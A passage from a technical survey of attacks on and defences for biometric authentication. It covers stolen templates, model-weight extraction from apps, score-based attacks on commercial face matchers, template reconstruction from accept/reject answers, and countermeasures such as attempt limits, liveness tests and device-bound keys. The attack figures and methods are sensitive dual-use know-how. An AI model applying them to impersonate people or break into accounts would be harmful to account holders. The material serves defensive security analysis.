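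Storing templates is still safer than storing photographs. A thief can use stolen photographs immediately against any system, but stolen templates have a much lower success rate without the right extractor. Shen, Gan and Xia cite a Chinese regulation, in force since June 2025, that generally forbids organisations from keeping raw face images without separate consent and directs them to use extracted features instead.

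## How much keeping the model secret helps

An attacker with stolen templates does much better with the right extractor, and one who searches by gradient needs the network's weights. Hiding the network therefore looks like a cheap defence for an operator. Several studies since 2019 allow a comparison of attackers with and without the model.

### The arguments for and against

Without the weights, an attacker has to guess using a substitute network or query the real one. Queries often cost money, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated in 2015 that they would lengthen an attack from minutes to weeks. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking High Confidence* that when an attack chooses each query based on the previous answer, it produces patterns that a provider can detect and block.

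The clearest measured benefit of secrecy is against an attack on systems that, like Face ID, keep updating the stored template after enrolment. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied an attacker with one photograph of the user and access to the camera, who tries to shift the template step by step until the system accepts the attacker's own face. Attackers who knew the extractor succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts, while those who had to prepare with other networks succeeded in about 15%. Secrecy therefore cut the success rate by roughly four fifths, though the networks are now seven years old.

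The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a description of it, so that only the key has to stay secret. A key is short, belongs to one user or device, and can be replaced quickly. A face extractor has none of these advantages. All users share it, any engineer or supplier who handles the file could leak it, and an operator who replaces it has to enrol everyone again.

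Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should still be safe if its model leaks. It doesn't require publishing the model, so an operator who follows it can also keep the weights private and treat the extra trouble for the attacker as a bonus.

### Weights that ship with an app

Kilany and Mahfouz expect designers to keep their parameters secret, but a network that runs on a phone must be stored on that phone. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption.

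Encryption gave limited protection because a phone has to decrypt a model to run it, and the attacker owns the phone. Sun and colleagues report that they used deliberately simple analysis to recover the models from 66% of the apps that encrypted them. They also give a narrower count, in which 18 recovered models affected 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. Both figures reflect what an attacker with modest skills could do, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound.

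The second count also shows that one leak can affect many apps. Many developers buy face recognition or liveness detection from a specialist supplier instead of training their own networks, so the same file appears in many apps. The recovered models included both kinds. A bank gains little by guarding its own copy if another developer's photo app contains the same network.

More recent work suggests that the situation has not improved much. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, reports that one study of more than 200,000 Android apps extracted 16,500 models. In other work, researchers used a tool called DeMistify to run the models in 1,250 of 1,511 top apps (83%) under their own control. The review also reports that advanced methods that read a phone's memory or its physical side effects often worked in the laboratory but failed on real apps.

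*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) covers 1,137 model files that ship with Apple's operating systems on six platforms. It reports that the models' weights were readable and that nothing checked their integrity while the models ran. This doesn't show that the Face ID networks are equally exposed, because the phone runs them in the Secure Enclave.

Isolated hardware of that kind is the most credible way to keep a model secret on a device the attacker owns. *THEMIS*, a paper on protecting models inside apps, describes it as robust but rarely adopted in mobile products, partly because it is complicated to use with models from other suppliers.

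### What a commercial service gives away

A model on a server is easier to keep secret because users never receive the file. Amazon's face-comparison service, for example, takes two pictures and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Amazon does not disclose the network or the formula that produces the score.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested how much this conceals in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. They tried to generate faces that looked unlike a given person, for example by showing someone of another sex, but that Amazon's service would still match to that person. They first used only their own networks, hoping the faces would also work on Amazon's service. Then they also used 100 scores from Amazon, all requested in one batch. The table shows how many faces passed, with ranges across the five target groups for the generated faces (male, female, white, Black and Asian).

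| Amazon's threshold | Own networks only | With 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 80, the default | 22–63% | 92–99% |
| 99, recommended for police work | 1–7% | 9–41% |

This test used pictures of celebrities. On FairFace, a dataset balanced across ethnic groups, almost no faces transferred at the default threshold, but 91% to 94% passed when the same method used the service's scores. Secrecy protected very well against an attacker who relied on transfer alone, but a hundred scores from the service were enough to cancel that protection.

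The attacker already had a picture of the person to be matched, and that picture would have passed without any computation, so these figures do not measure break-ins. The danger is false profiles. The researchers generated faces from their own selfies, registered them as profile pictures on three dating apps, then passed the apps' live checks with their real faces. Two of the apps are publicly known to use Amazon's service. A face prepared using a commercial service's scores can therefore work in other companies' products, even though those companies never gave the attacker any access.

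### When the hidden network was easier to fool

The same department at Hanyang University in Seoul then studied the harder problem of a real impersonation. In *Breaking High Confidence* (August 2026), Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the enrolled person and has no photograph of them, but can submit 100 pictures and see a similarity score for each.

A similarity score measures how close a stored template is to a known face. Separately trained networks use different coordinates but arrange people in much the same way relative to one another. Someone who knows how similar a template is to 100 reference faces can therefore estimate where the same person would lie in a public network's coordinates and generate a face for that position.

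On Amazon's service, at a threshold of 99, 93% of these faces passed when the targets came from the LFW photographs, and 95% and 97% passed on two other collections. The faces barely resembled their targets. An earlier method with the same number of queries reached at most 0.3%. The fees came to about $0.10 per target, so charging per query does little to deter this attack.

The researchers also attacked open networks at a threshold they estimated to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. One target was the attacker's own network, which they call the white-box case. For the others, the attacker worked from that network without using the target's weights.

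| Network attacked | Compared with the attacker's network | Faces that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Identical | 77% |
| TopoFR | Same structure, related training data | 89% |
| SphereFace-R | Same structure, related training data | 85% |
| ViT-KPRPE | Different structure, data and training objective | 33% |
| Network trained to spread out its embeddings | Same structure | 41% |
| Network trained for strict thresholds | Same structure | 0.1% |

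The attack fooled two hidden networks more often than the one the attacker owned. The reason, according to the researchers, is that these networks spread their embeddings less evenly. With 100 scores, the attacker learns the template's position along 100 directions and nothing about the other 412. If embeddings spread evenly over all 512 directions, the best reconstruction would reach an average similarity of only about

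√(100 / 512) ≈ 0.44,

which is below the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 in this test. Real embeddings crowd into fewer directions, so the 100 scores capture more of them. The researchers' measurements correspond to a best similarity of about 0.73 for SphereFace-R and 0.68 for TopoFR, compared with 0.62 for the attacker's own network. That advantage outweighed the errors from working with the wrong network.

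The explanation also fits the networks that resisted, except the last. ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the attacker's network in every respect, crowds its embeddings less. The fifth network in the table was trained with a method designed to spread embeddings out, and its best similarity falls to about 0.56, barely above the threshold. The last network resisted because it arranges faces differently from the public networks, so the attacker's position estimates are wrong from the start.

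The table is not evidence that hiding a model makes it weaker. The white-box attacker had the weights but not the template, so it had to learn the template's position from 100 scores. With a photograph of the victim, the attacker would not have needed the scores. The targets also differ in how crowded their embeddings are, as well as in whether the attacker has a copy of the model. Isolating the value of secrecy would require attacking the same network twice, once with its own weights and once with a substitute.

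The estimated threshold at an FMR of one in a million may also be too high. For the attacker's network, the estimate rises by about 0.055 with each tenfold cut in the FMR, from 0.14 at 1 in 100 to 0.31 at 1 in 100,000, then jumps to 0.54 at one in a million. Each estimate uses 4,096 people, or 8.4 million pairs, so about eight pairs determine the last value. A few people who appear in the collection under two names could cause such a jump. If so, the attack faced a much stricter threshold than intended, and the correct one would let more of the faces through. At 1 in 100,000, over 99% of the faces passed on ArcFace, TopoFR and ViT-KPRPE, so knowing the weights made almost no difference.

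Operators cannot simply adopt the stricter setting, because it can reject many genuine users. On AgeDB, the collection with large age gaps, the four ordinary networks accepted only 32% to 59% of genuine pairs at the stricter setting of 0.52 to 0.55. Generated faces passed more often. On ViT-KPRPE, 50% of them were accepted, compared with 32% of genuine photographs. A generated face imitates the stored photograph, while the real user is some years older than in that photograph.

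Hiding the score would stop this attack in its present form. Amazon sends scores to the company that uses its service, and that company doesn't need to show them to the person logging in. Kim and colleagues object that insiders can still see the raw responses. That is true, but hiding the score would still limit the attack to a much smaller group of people. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also worry that European laws on artificial intelligence and data protection may require scores as a form of explanation. They cite the laws only in general and no ruling that requires scores, and a company can explain a refused login without giving a number to two decimal places.

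If a service has to return scores, it can add noise to them, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. It can also change the network. A prototype that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch for a higher threshold cut the success of their 2025 attack by over 80% with the same number of queries. Together with the last row of the table, this suggests that using a network unlike the public ones protects a system better than keeping the network secret. If a company fine-tunes a popular public extractor and hides the result, its network is secret but still much like the public one.

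### A network in place of stored profiles

Some behavioural systems, which recognise people by how they swipe or draw, do not keep a database of users' recordings. They train one network on everybody's data, with one output per user, and then delete the recordings. At login the network assigns each new sample to a user, and the system accepts the login if enough samples are assigned to the claimed user. This design is meant to protect privacy, since a thief would find no profiles to steal.

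Islam and Safavi-Naini (2021) showed in *Model Inversion for Impersonation in Behavioral Authentication Systems* that an attacker can reconstruct usable profiles from such a network's answers without knowing its weights or training data. The attacker does know the network's general layout and can collect samples from people who aren't enrolled. For each submitted sample, the network returns only its top choice and its confidence in that choice.

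That is very little information, because the network's full output contains a probability for every user. Islam and Safavi-Naini trained a simple classifier on the network's outputs and used it to estimate the missing probabilities. They then trained a second network to take an output and generate a sample that would produce it. Given an output that identifies the victim with high confidence, this inverse network generates artificial behaviour for that person.

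They tried this on swipes from one existing system and on another that asks users to draw circles. The target networks named the right user for 95% and 98% of fresh test samples. When a login required the network to assign at least 70% of the samples to the claimed user, the artificial profiles were accepted as 45% of the swipe users and 30% of the circle users.

Those percentages stand for 9 of 20 people and 29 of 97, so the first could easily have been quite different with other users. The attacker also sent as many queries as the method required, and the researchers leave reducing that number to later work. They measured whether the system accepted the artificial swipes, not how closely the swipes resembled the victim's own, so the result matters for logins but is weaker evidence about privacy. Even so, it removes the main reason for the design. The network still held the deleted profiles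 in a form that its answers could reveal, even with the weights kept on the server.

### Why a yes-or-no answer gives away a template

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2025) showed that enough accept-or-reject decisions determine the whole template, even though each one reveals only a single bit. The paper demonstrated this for systems that keep the template encrypted even during the comparison, so the attacker never needs to break the encryption.

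The weakness is the shape of the acceptance region, which is centred on the template because the system measures distance equally in all directions. Suppose a template is a single number, 0.5, and the system accepts anything within 0.3 of it. Someone who finds the two ends of the accepted range, 0.2 and 0.8, knows that the template is halfway between them. With two numbers, the region is a disc, and three points on its edge determine the centre. With d numbers, the region is a d-dimensional ball, and d + 1 points on its surface are generally enough.

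With cosine similarity, the region is a cone with the template as its axis. Because the template's length is already known, d points on the cone's edge are enough to recover the template.

An attacker therefore has to find one input that the system accepts and then locate enough points on the edge of the region. For systems that compare squared distances, the expected number of attempts is

1/FMR + P(d + 1),

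where d is the length of the embedding and P is the number of attempts spent on each point, which sets the precision. The first term is the average number of strangers' embeddings that the attacker has to try before one matches. The table uses d = 512 and P = 20, the values in the experiments. Rahimi and colleagues tested the first two rows, and the others follow from the formula.

| FMR | Finding an accepted input | Locating the edge | Total attempts |
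|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,260 | 10,360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,260 | 11,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,260 | 20,260 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,260 | 1,010,260 |

A stricter threshold increases the number of attempts needed for the first step but not the second. For cosine similarity, the total is 1/FMR + Pd attempts, which saves only 20 attempts.

The researchers recovered the templates of 300 people from LFW almost exactly. Simply averaging the embeddings of all the strangers who happened to match failed with the same number of attempts. The average was off by 29% to 39% of the threshold because real faces aren't spread evenly around the template, a bias that adding more faces does not correct.

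An attacker needs only one accepted input to get into the account. Further attempts let the attacker recover the template and rebuild a face from it for use elsewhere. The next table shows how often the rebuilt faces passed at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. "Another system" means one that uses the other of the experiment's two extractors.

| Where the rebuilt face is presented | ArcFace template | FaceNet template |
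|---|---|---|
| Same extractor, same photograph enrolled | 99% | 100% |
| Same extractor, another photograph | 77% | 95% |
| Another system, same photograph | 69% | 49% |
| Another system, another photograph | 55% | 34% |

The last row describes an attacker who probes one company's login and then uses the result at another. Both networks in this experiment are public and widely used, and a network trained in an unusual way might resist the attack better.

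The same researchers later extended the work in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026). Across two face datasets, both extractors and both comparison methods, they recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the templates with an error below 1% of the threshold. They also cut the number of attempts from more than 10,000 to about 2,000 by using a generator of realistic faces, which rules out positions where no human face would lie. This reduces only the attempts needed at the edge, so at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, finding a first match would still take about 10,000 attempts.

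When the system returned similarity scores instead of yes or no, about 50 queries were enough. Withholding the scores is a simple measure that forces the attacker to make at least 40 times as many queries, but it doesn't make the attack impossible.

The result applies only if the attacker can submit embeddings directly to the matcher. This is possible when a server trusts the embeddings that a phone sends, but not when the attacker has only a camera. The system must also allow thousands of attempts on one account, which a limit on attempts would prevent.

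The researchers also assume that the attacker can run the system's exact extractor, and keeping it secret makes the attack much harder. Without the extractor, the attacker can't produce realistic embeddings for the first step and would have to try random ones. At a similarity threshold of 0.3, random embeddings match about two times in a trillion, so the first success would take around 500 billion attempts instead of 10,000. Rahimi and colleagues leave open whether a similar public network could replace the real one. The results from Hanyang University make that plausible when the attacker can see scores, but nobody has yet shown it for systems that return only yes or no.

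### What secrecy buys for each storage design

On a phone that stores the template and runs the extractor and the comparison in isolated hardware, keeping the model secret adds modest protection. The attacker's main obstacles are the inaccessible template, the sensor and the limit on attempts. A leaked extractor would make it easier to prepare an input from a photograph of the owner, but the attacker would still have to get that input past the depth camera.

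Secrecy helps more when a server receives pictures and runs the extractor itself, because the operator can keep the model file out of reach. The 2025 tests on Amazon's service show that attacks that rely only on transfer from other models then succeed much less often. The benefit depends on hiding the score from the person logging in and on using a network that differs substantially from the ones anyone can download. A company that rents a commercial extractor gives up part of the secrecy, because an attacker can rent it too.

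If the phone computes the embedding and the server only compares, hiding the extractor is very unlikely to work. The network is in the app, and the server accepts embeddings, the kind of input that template recovery requires. The operator should plan for an attacker who has the weights, and rely on attempt limits and on proof that an embedding came from a genuine device.

In systems with a classifier for each user, the weights are both the model and the user's record, so Kissner's advice to guard a model file like a database of passwords applies to them most of all. Secrecy does not stop attacks with random inputs, which passed many of the classifiers Zhao and colleagues tested. It also does not stop attackers from reconstructing profiles through queries if the system reports its confidence. An operator who deletes the original recordings and keeps only a network still has to protect the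 network's outputs.

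## Defences in the classifier and the login procedure

An operator whose network has leaked, or was public from the start, can still train the classifier so that fewer inputs open an account. The operator can also change the login procedure to limit how many inputs an attacker can try and where they may come from, and to require something besides the biometric input.

### Teaching a classifier to reject noise

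Many per-user classifiers accept random vectors because ordinary training leaves the empty parts of the feature space unlabelled. Zhao and colleagues fill those parts with noise vectors labelled as other people. Each user's training set is then one third the user's own samples, one third real samples from other people and one third noise.

They draw each feature of the noise from a beta distribution, a family of curves for random numbers between 0 and 1. If the user's average for the feature is μ, the two numbers that set the curve's shape are

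α = |0.5 − μ| + 0.5 and β = 0.5,

and if μ is above 0.5, they subtract the result from 1. For a user with an average of 0.5, most of the noise falls near 0 or near 1. For a user with an average of 0.1, the noise averages 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and is densest near 1, at the far end of the range. The classifier therefore gets its artificial strangers mostly where the user's own samples are rare.

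The table shows the share of random vectors accepted and the false match rate (FMR) before and after this training. Both rates are measured at the threshold that gives the equal error rate (EER).

| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, random vectors | 24% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| Gait, FMR | 16% → 16% | 14% → 14% | 9% → 9% | 21.5% → 17% |
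| Touch, random vectors | 49% → 1% | 41% → 3% | 23% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| Touch, FMR | 32.5% → 34% | 26.5% → 26.5% | 21% → 21% | 32.5% → 37.5% |
| Face, random vectors | 15% → 11% | 1% → 1% | 78% → 0% | 10% → 4% |
| Face, FMR | 5% → 6.5% | 4% → 4% | 3% → 3% | 9.5% → 6.5% |
| Voice, random vectors | 8% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 8% → 2% |
| Voice, FMR | 3% → 3% | 2% → 2% | 4% → 4% | 11.5% → 9% |

The random forest on faces, the worst case in the original experiment, went from accepting 78% of random vectors to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. The paper's introduction puts the number of set-ups in which random vectors ended up less successful than strangers at 15 of 16, and a later section gives all 16, but the table shows 14. The two exceptions are the linear SVM on faces, which still accepted 11% of random vectors and 6.5% of strangers, and the linear SVM on voices, which accepted 6% and 3%. These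 failures may be due to the linear SVM's flat border, which can't enclose the user's samples, though the same classifier did well on touch.

The loss of accuracy was small. The error rate stayed the same in ten set-ups, fell in three and rose in three. The largest rise was for the neural network on touch data, from 32.5% to 37.5%. Because the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal at this threshold, that system would also reject its rightful user more often.

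A "0%" in the table means less than 0.5%. At 0.4%, an attacker who tried ten random vectors would get in about 4% of the time. The rounded figures therefore don't show whether any of these classifiers resists random vectors as well as NIST wants a system to resist strangers.

Noise of this kind barely affected attacks with random images and random swipes. The linear SVM's acceptance rate fell only from 45% to 44% for random swipes, and rose from 12% to 14% for random images. The noise samples almost never fall in the tiny region to which the extractor maps random images. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran random images and random swipes through the feature extraction and added the results to the training set as a fourth group. Afterwards, no classifier accepted more than 3% of either, but the linear SVM's error rate on faces rose from 5% to 7.5%.

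The researchers tested these classifiers on the same kind of static they had used for training. A different kind of artificial image might fall in a region that neither group of noise covers, so a developer would need to test with several kinds.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use the method in reverse, inserting noise labelled as the user's own samples into the training data. The acceptance region could then grow to almost the whole feature space. A system that keeps learning after enrolment therefore has to protect its new samples. NIST allows such updating to keep up with changes in the user, but requires a time limit and tells operators to erase the samples immediately afterwards.

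Noise training's protection against random guessing doesn't depend on keeping the model secret, because guessing doesn't use the weights. But an attacker who has the weights has little reason to guess, because they can follow a gradient to a small acceptance region as well as to a large one.

### Training against calculated changes

Adversarial training is the standard answer to inputs calculated from a gradient. At each step, the developer first searches for the small change to a training picture that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the changed picture right. In symbols, the training looks for weights w that minimise the average over all pictures of

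max L(f(x + η), y),

where L is the error, f is the network with weights w, x is the picture, y is the person in it, and η is any change of at most ε per pixel. Because the search for η takes several steps, each round of training needs many times more computation than usual.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured in *RobFR* how much adversarial training protects face verification. They trained networks against changes of up to 8 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and attacked them with full access to the weights. To make one person's photograph pass as another's, a repeated-step attack typically had to change pixels by about 1 for 15 ordinary networks and by 10 to 13 for the adversarially trained ones. When the researchers limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, the advantage was smaller, with the adversarially trained networks requiring roughly four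 times as much change as the ordinary ones. Those networks had been trained only against changes limited per pixel.

Adversarial training made the networks much less accurate. The best ordinary networks were right on 99.7% of the pairs in LFW, a public photograph collection, and the adversarially trained ones on 85% to 91%. Even 91% overstates how well they would work in a login, because it is measured at the threshold with the fewest errors overall. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined four such networks, which accepted 7% to 17% of strangers at that threshold and only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%. No phone or bank could use a login that rejects its customers half the time, and NIST's FMR limit is ten times stricter than 0.1%.

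These networks date from 2020 and were trained on a fairly small set of faces. Kilany and Mahfouz describe later variants that lose less accuracy, so the trade-off has probably improved.

Adversarial training also does little for a login for a more basic reason. It forces an attacker to change the picture more, which matters when a person might look at it, such as a clerk who checks a passport application. An attacker who feeds pictures to an unattended login can change every pixel as much as they like. They can also submit an unaltered photograph of the customer, which even a perfectly robust network has to accept.

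Kim and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks against generated faces rather than altered photographs. Their attack failed every time when it used 100 similarity scores, but succeeded in up to 12% of cases without them. The researchers suspect that these networks arrange faces so differently from the attacker's own network that the scores misled the attack. If so, the networks were protected by that difference, and publishing their weights would weaken the protection because attackers could then use the network itself instead of their own.

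A certified network comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter its decision. Kim and colleagues also attacked a certified network that accepted 84% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, much more than with adversarial training. Between 76% and 91% of the generated faces passed. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only small changes to an existing picture, not entirely new faces.

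Their own prototype instead changes the training, which pushes each person's pictures closer together than usual and compares randomly chosen halves of the embedding separately, so that no small group of numbers dominates the result. Pictures of one person then become so similar that the developer can raise the threshold from around 0.2 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Generated faces matched 97–100% of the time on two ordinary networks, but only 2.5–16% of the time on the prototype. The attacker in this test did not have the prototype's weights.

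### Filters in front of the network

Developers can also clean or inspect the input without changing the recogniser. Yang and colleagues tried several simple filters, which barely reduced accuracy. Compressing each picture as a JPEG roughly doubled the change that the repeated-step attack needed, but made no visible difference against the strongest attack. Randomly altering each picture before recognition worked better, but this result is probably too favourable because an attacker can average over many random alterations.

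Newer filters use a generator to rebuild the picture without the calculated pattern, which researchers call purification. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes such a filter, reports that it handles attacks better than adversarial training does, whether or not the training covered that kind of attack. The paper also reports good results on face pictures with ArcFace and two other recognisers.

However, a filter that stops attacks designed for an unprotected network may not stop one designed to get past the filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested this on general image classifiers. Each filter worked against ordinary attacks, but all were sensitive to similar patterns, and attacks calculated against one filter also got through others in the same family. Keeping a filter secret therefore adds little protection if it resembles a public one.

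Detectors reject suspicious pictures instead of cleaning them. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, attackers can also get past many of these, and detectors for faces have worked mostly in tests with a small, fixed set of people. One design, FaceGuard, cleans only the pictures its detector flags, to avoid spoiling genuine ones and rejecting their owners. All these filters can reduce the number of successful attacks, but leaked weights remain a concern even when they are used.

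### Limits on attempts

NIST's limits on attempts don't depend on the model. A biometric system may allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it has a liveness test that meets NIST's requirements. After that, it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with such a test, it must disable biometric login and offer another method if the user has one. Agencies may set lower limits.

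The protection these numbers provide depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (NIST's highest FMR) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% (random vectors, radial SVM on faces) | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
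| 4% (random vectors, neural network on faces) | 18% | 34% | 87% | 98% |

The second and third rows use acceptance rates from after the noise training. An attempt limit therefore cannot replace a tight classifier, and a classifier that looks much improved can still be weak under a limit that is adequate against strangers. The rates are also averages, so the risk is lower for some users and higher for others.

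Limits on login attempts seem to protect well against template recovery. Working out a template from yes-or-no answers takes about 20,000 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with the original method and about 12,000 with the improved one. Both figures are over a hundred times the maximum NIST permits. The cap matters more than the delay, because with a 30-second wait and no cap, an attacker could make 20,000 attempts in about a week.

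NIST's cap on failed logins counts only consecutive failures, and NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures after a successful login. The cap works against the first stage of template recovery, the search for one input that the system accepts, because nearly every attempt fails. The second stage locates the edge of the acceptance region and mixes accepted inputs with rejected ones, so it may never produce a long run of failures. An attacker who starts with a good photograph of the customer can skip most of the first stage. An attacker in the second stage can already open the account, but the template is still worth protecting, so operators who accept embeddings from phones should also limit the total number of logins in a given period, including successful ones.

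The limit on attempts is also effective only if the system hides similarity scores. An attacker who sees them can recover a template with about 50 queries, and the attack on Amazon's service needed 100. Both fit within NIST's upper limit. A login that answers only yes or no makes the limit effective again, and the rightful user has little use for the score. Hiding the score doesn't help against an attacker who has a copy of a per-user classifier, because they can calculate it themselves.

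Several attacks avoid the counter altogether:

- An attacker with a stolen template or classifier can test inputs on their own computer and submit only the one that works.
- Someone who rents the same commercial service as the login system can query it through their own account, where the login system's counter doesn't run.
- An attacker who doesn't care whose account opens can make a few attempts on each of many. At five attempts per account and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, ordinary strangers' faces would open about 50 accounts out of 100,000.

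To detect an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts, the operator has to count attempts across accounts. NIST suggests looking at the internet address, location, timing and browser details of attempts, testing for automated programs, and imposing waiting times that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour. These measures also address the main drawback of a strict limit on failed attempts, which is that anybody can lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

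### Liveness tests and what certification covers

NIST requires a liveness test for face recognition, recommends one for fingerprints and irises, and forbids voice comparison. In testing, a system should accept fewer than 7% of fakes made to impersonate the user.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, certifies biometric components at four levels. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits for a laboratory test.

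| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Rightful users rejected | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted, for each type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |

A later passage in the same document gives different figures for strangers, 1% at levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% at levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer must supply its own evidence for that rate.

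FIDO counts a whole transaction, which may include several captures before the system accepts or rejects, so its rates aren't directly comparable with a rate per comparison. It also limits how many fingers a user may enrol. With a false acceptance rate of F per finger and B fingers, the combined rate

1 − (1 − F)ᴮ

may not exceed 1 in 10,000. A reader that achieves 1 in 50,000 can store five fingers, and one that achieves only 1 in 10,000 can store one.

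The laboratory tries 14 types of fake, and since 2023 the tests have included deepfake videos. Repeated attempts can still succeed under the 7% limit. If each attempt with the worst type of fake had an independent 7% chance, at least one of five would succeed 30% of the time, and at least one of ten, the number NIST allows to systems with a good liveness test, 52% of the time. Real products are probably safer than this, because FIDO expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail the test by bad luck, and because a mask that fails once is likely to fail again.

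These rates apply to the types of fake in the test, not to a pattern that an attacker calculates from the liveness detector's weights. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, projecting a light pattern onto the attacker's face can also get around traditional liveness checks, since the face under the light is real. They also describe Echo-FAS, which checks for a live face with a loudspeaker and a microphone. Acoustic evidence is harder to forge with a picture alone, so leaked weights weaken this kind of check less.

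### Proving where the picture came from

A liveness test can't help much if the attacker replaces the camera's output with a recording of a living person. NIST recommends that the system also check the sensor and the device it belongs to. The sensor can identify itself cryptographically, someone can test its performance, or the device can supply an attestation, which is a signed statement about things such as its manufacturer, condition and security features. If a server does the comparison, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or device before capture and to use a protected connection to it.

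A signature shows which device sent a picture and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature has to cover something new each time, or an attacker could send an old signed picture again. Usually, the server sends a random number with each request, and the device signs it together with its answer. NIST asks for at least 64 random bits when a device proves possession of a key in this way. Knowing the network's weights does not help an attacker forge the signature or predict the number.

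These defences don't stop a mask in front of a genuine camera, and they fail if the attacker controls the hardware that produces the signature. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tampered replacement part sent false touches to a phone. Likewise, a protected chip doesn't help if it accepts pictures from any program on the phone, so it has to verify that each picture came from the camera.

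The login procedure can also randomise the capture. FIDO's examples are shining coloured lights on the face in a random order and asking the user to say a phrase they didn't know in advance. The attacker then has to produce a matching video within seconds, which becomes easier as video generators get faster. FIDO claims only that randomisation may help, particularly against less sophisticated attackers. It also makes every login slower.

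FIDO's requirements on injection are much weaker than those on fakes. They apply only to its separate programme for remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with an identity document. The manufacturer must describe its protections against injection and replay. The laboratory checks that the description meets the requirement but does not run attack tests, though later versions may add them. A certificate is thus evidence that the product stops printed photographs and masks, but hardly any that it stops injected video. The programme does limit each user to five transactions.

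### A key that stays on the device

NIST requires a physical authenticator alongside a biometric. This can be a phone, and the strongest arrangement uses the biometric to unlock a cryptographic key. The phone holds a private key and the server stores the matching public key. To log in, the user presents a face or a finger, and the phone compares it with its stored template. If they match, the phone signs a random number sent by the server. The server checks the signature and never receives the face, the embedding or the score.

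An attacker with the customer's photograph, the network's weights and even a copy of the template still can't log in from their own computer, because they don't have the key. The server's database contains nothing that a generator could turn into a face. To attack many accounts, an attacker would need many phones. The remaining threat is a thief who steals one phone, and the main defences against that are the attempt limit and the liveness test.

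For its highest level of assurance, NIST requires a key that the device cannot export, kept either in an isolated environment protected by hardware or in a separate processor with a controlled connection to the main one. Isolation also lets the chip enforce the attempt limit, and storing the templates and weights there too prevents malicious software from copying or replacing them. The design doesn't rely on a secret model, so an attacker still couldn't sign anything if the manufacturer published the extractor.

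At lower assurance levels, NIST allows users to copy keys to other devices through a cloud service. This helps when a phone breaks, but the account is then only as safe as that service. The key should also be tied to the website's address, as in the widely used WebAuthn standard, so that a fake site can't pass a signature on to the real one. A device that displays a one-time code after a fingerprint check lacks this protection, since the user can type the code into a fake site.

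NIST requires the biometric check for a login to be separate from unlocking the phone, except on devices that an organisation manages strictly. Where a login requires proof of the user's intent, face recognition also needs a deliberate action such as a tap, because a camera can capture a face without the user meaning to log in.

This approach requires every user to have a suitable device and keep it. People lose phones, so the service must offer another way into the account, and an attacker who can't imitate the face or steal the key will try that instead. If a service lets a customer enrol a new phone by uploading a selfie, it is again comparing pictures on a server, with every weakness the key was supposed to remove.

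## Protecting stored templates with keys

If the user's phone holds the key, the server does not need to store templates, but some services need a central database. An aid agency may want to check whether somebody has registered twice, and an entrance that recognises staff without a card has to compare each face with every stored record. Template protection is meant for such databases. The operator stores an altered form of each template, so that a thief who copies the file does not obtain embeddings that a generator can turn into faces.

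### Why an ordinary hash fails

Hashing fails for biometrics because two captures are almost never identical. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Classification to Consistent Templates* that a single-bit difference is enough to reject the user.

Suppose a developer reduces a face embedding to 512 bits, one for the sign of each number, and hashes them. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping between two photographs of the same person, all 512 bits agree with a probability of

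0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.6%.

To accept the rightful user 95% of the time, each bit would need to have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Rounding the numbers first doesn't solve the problem, because some of them always lie close to a rounding boundary. For example, 0.0449 rounds to 0.04, but 0.0451 rounds to 0.05.

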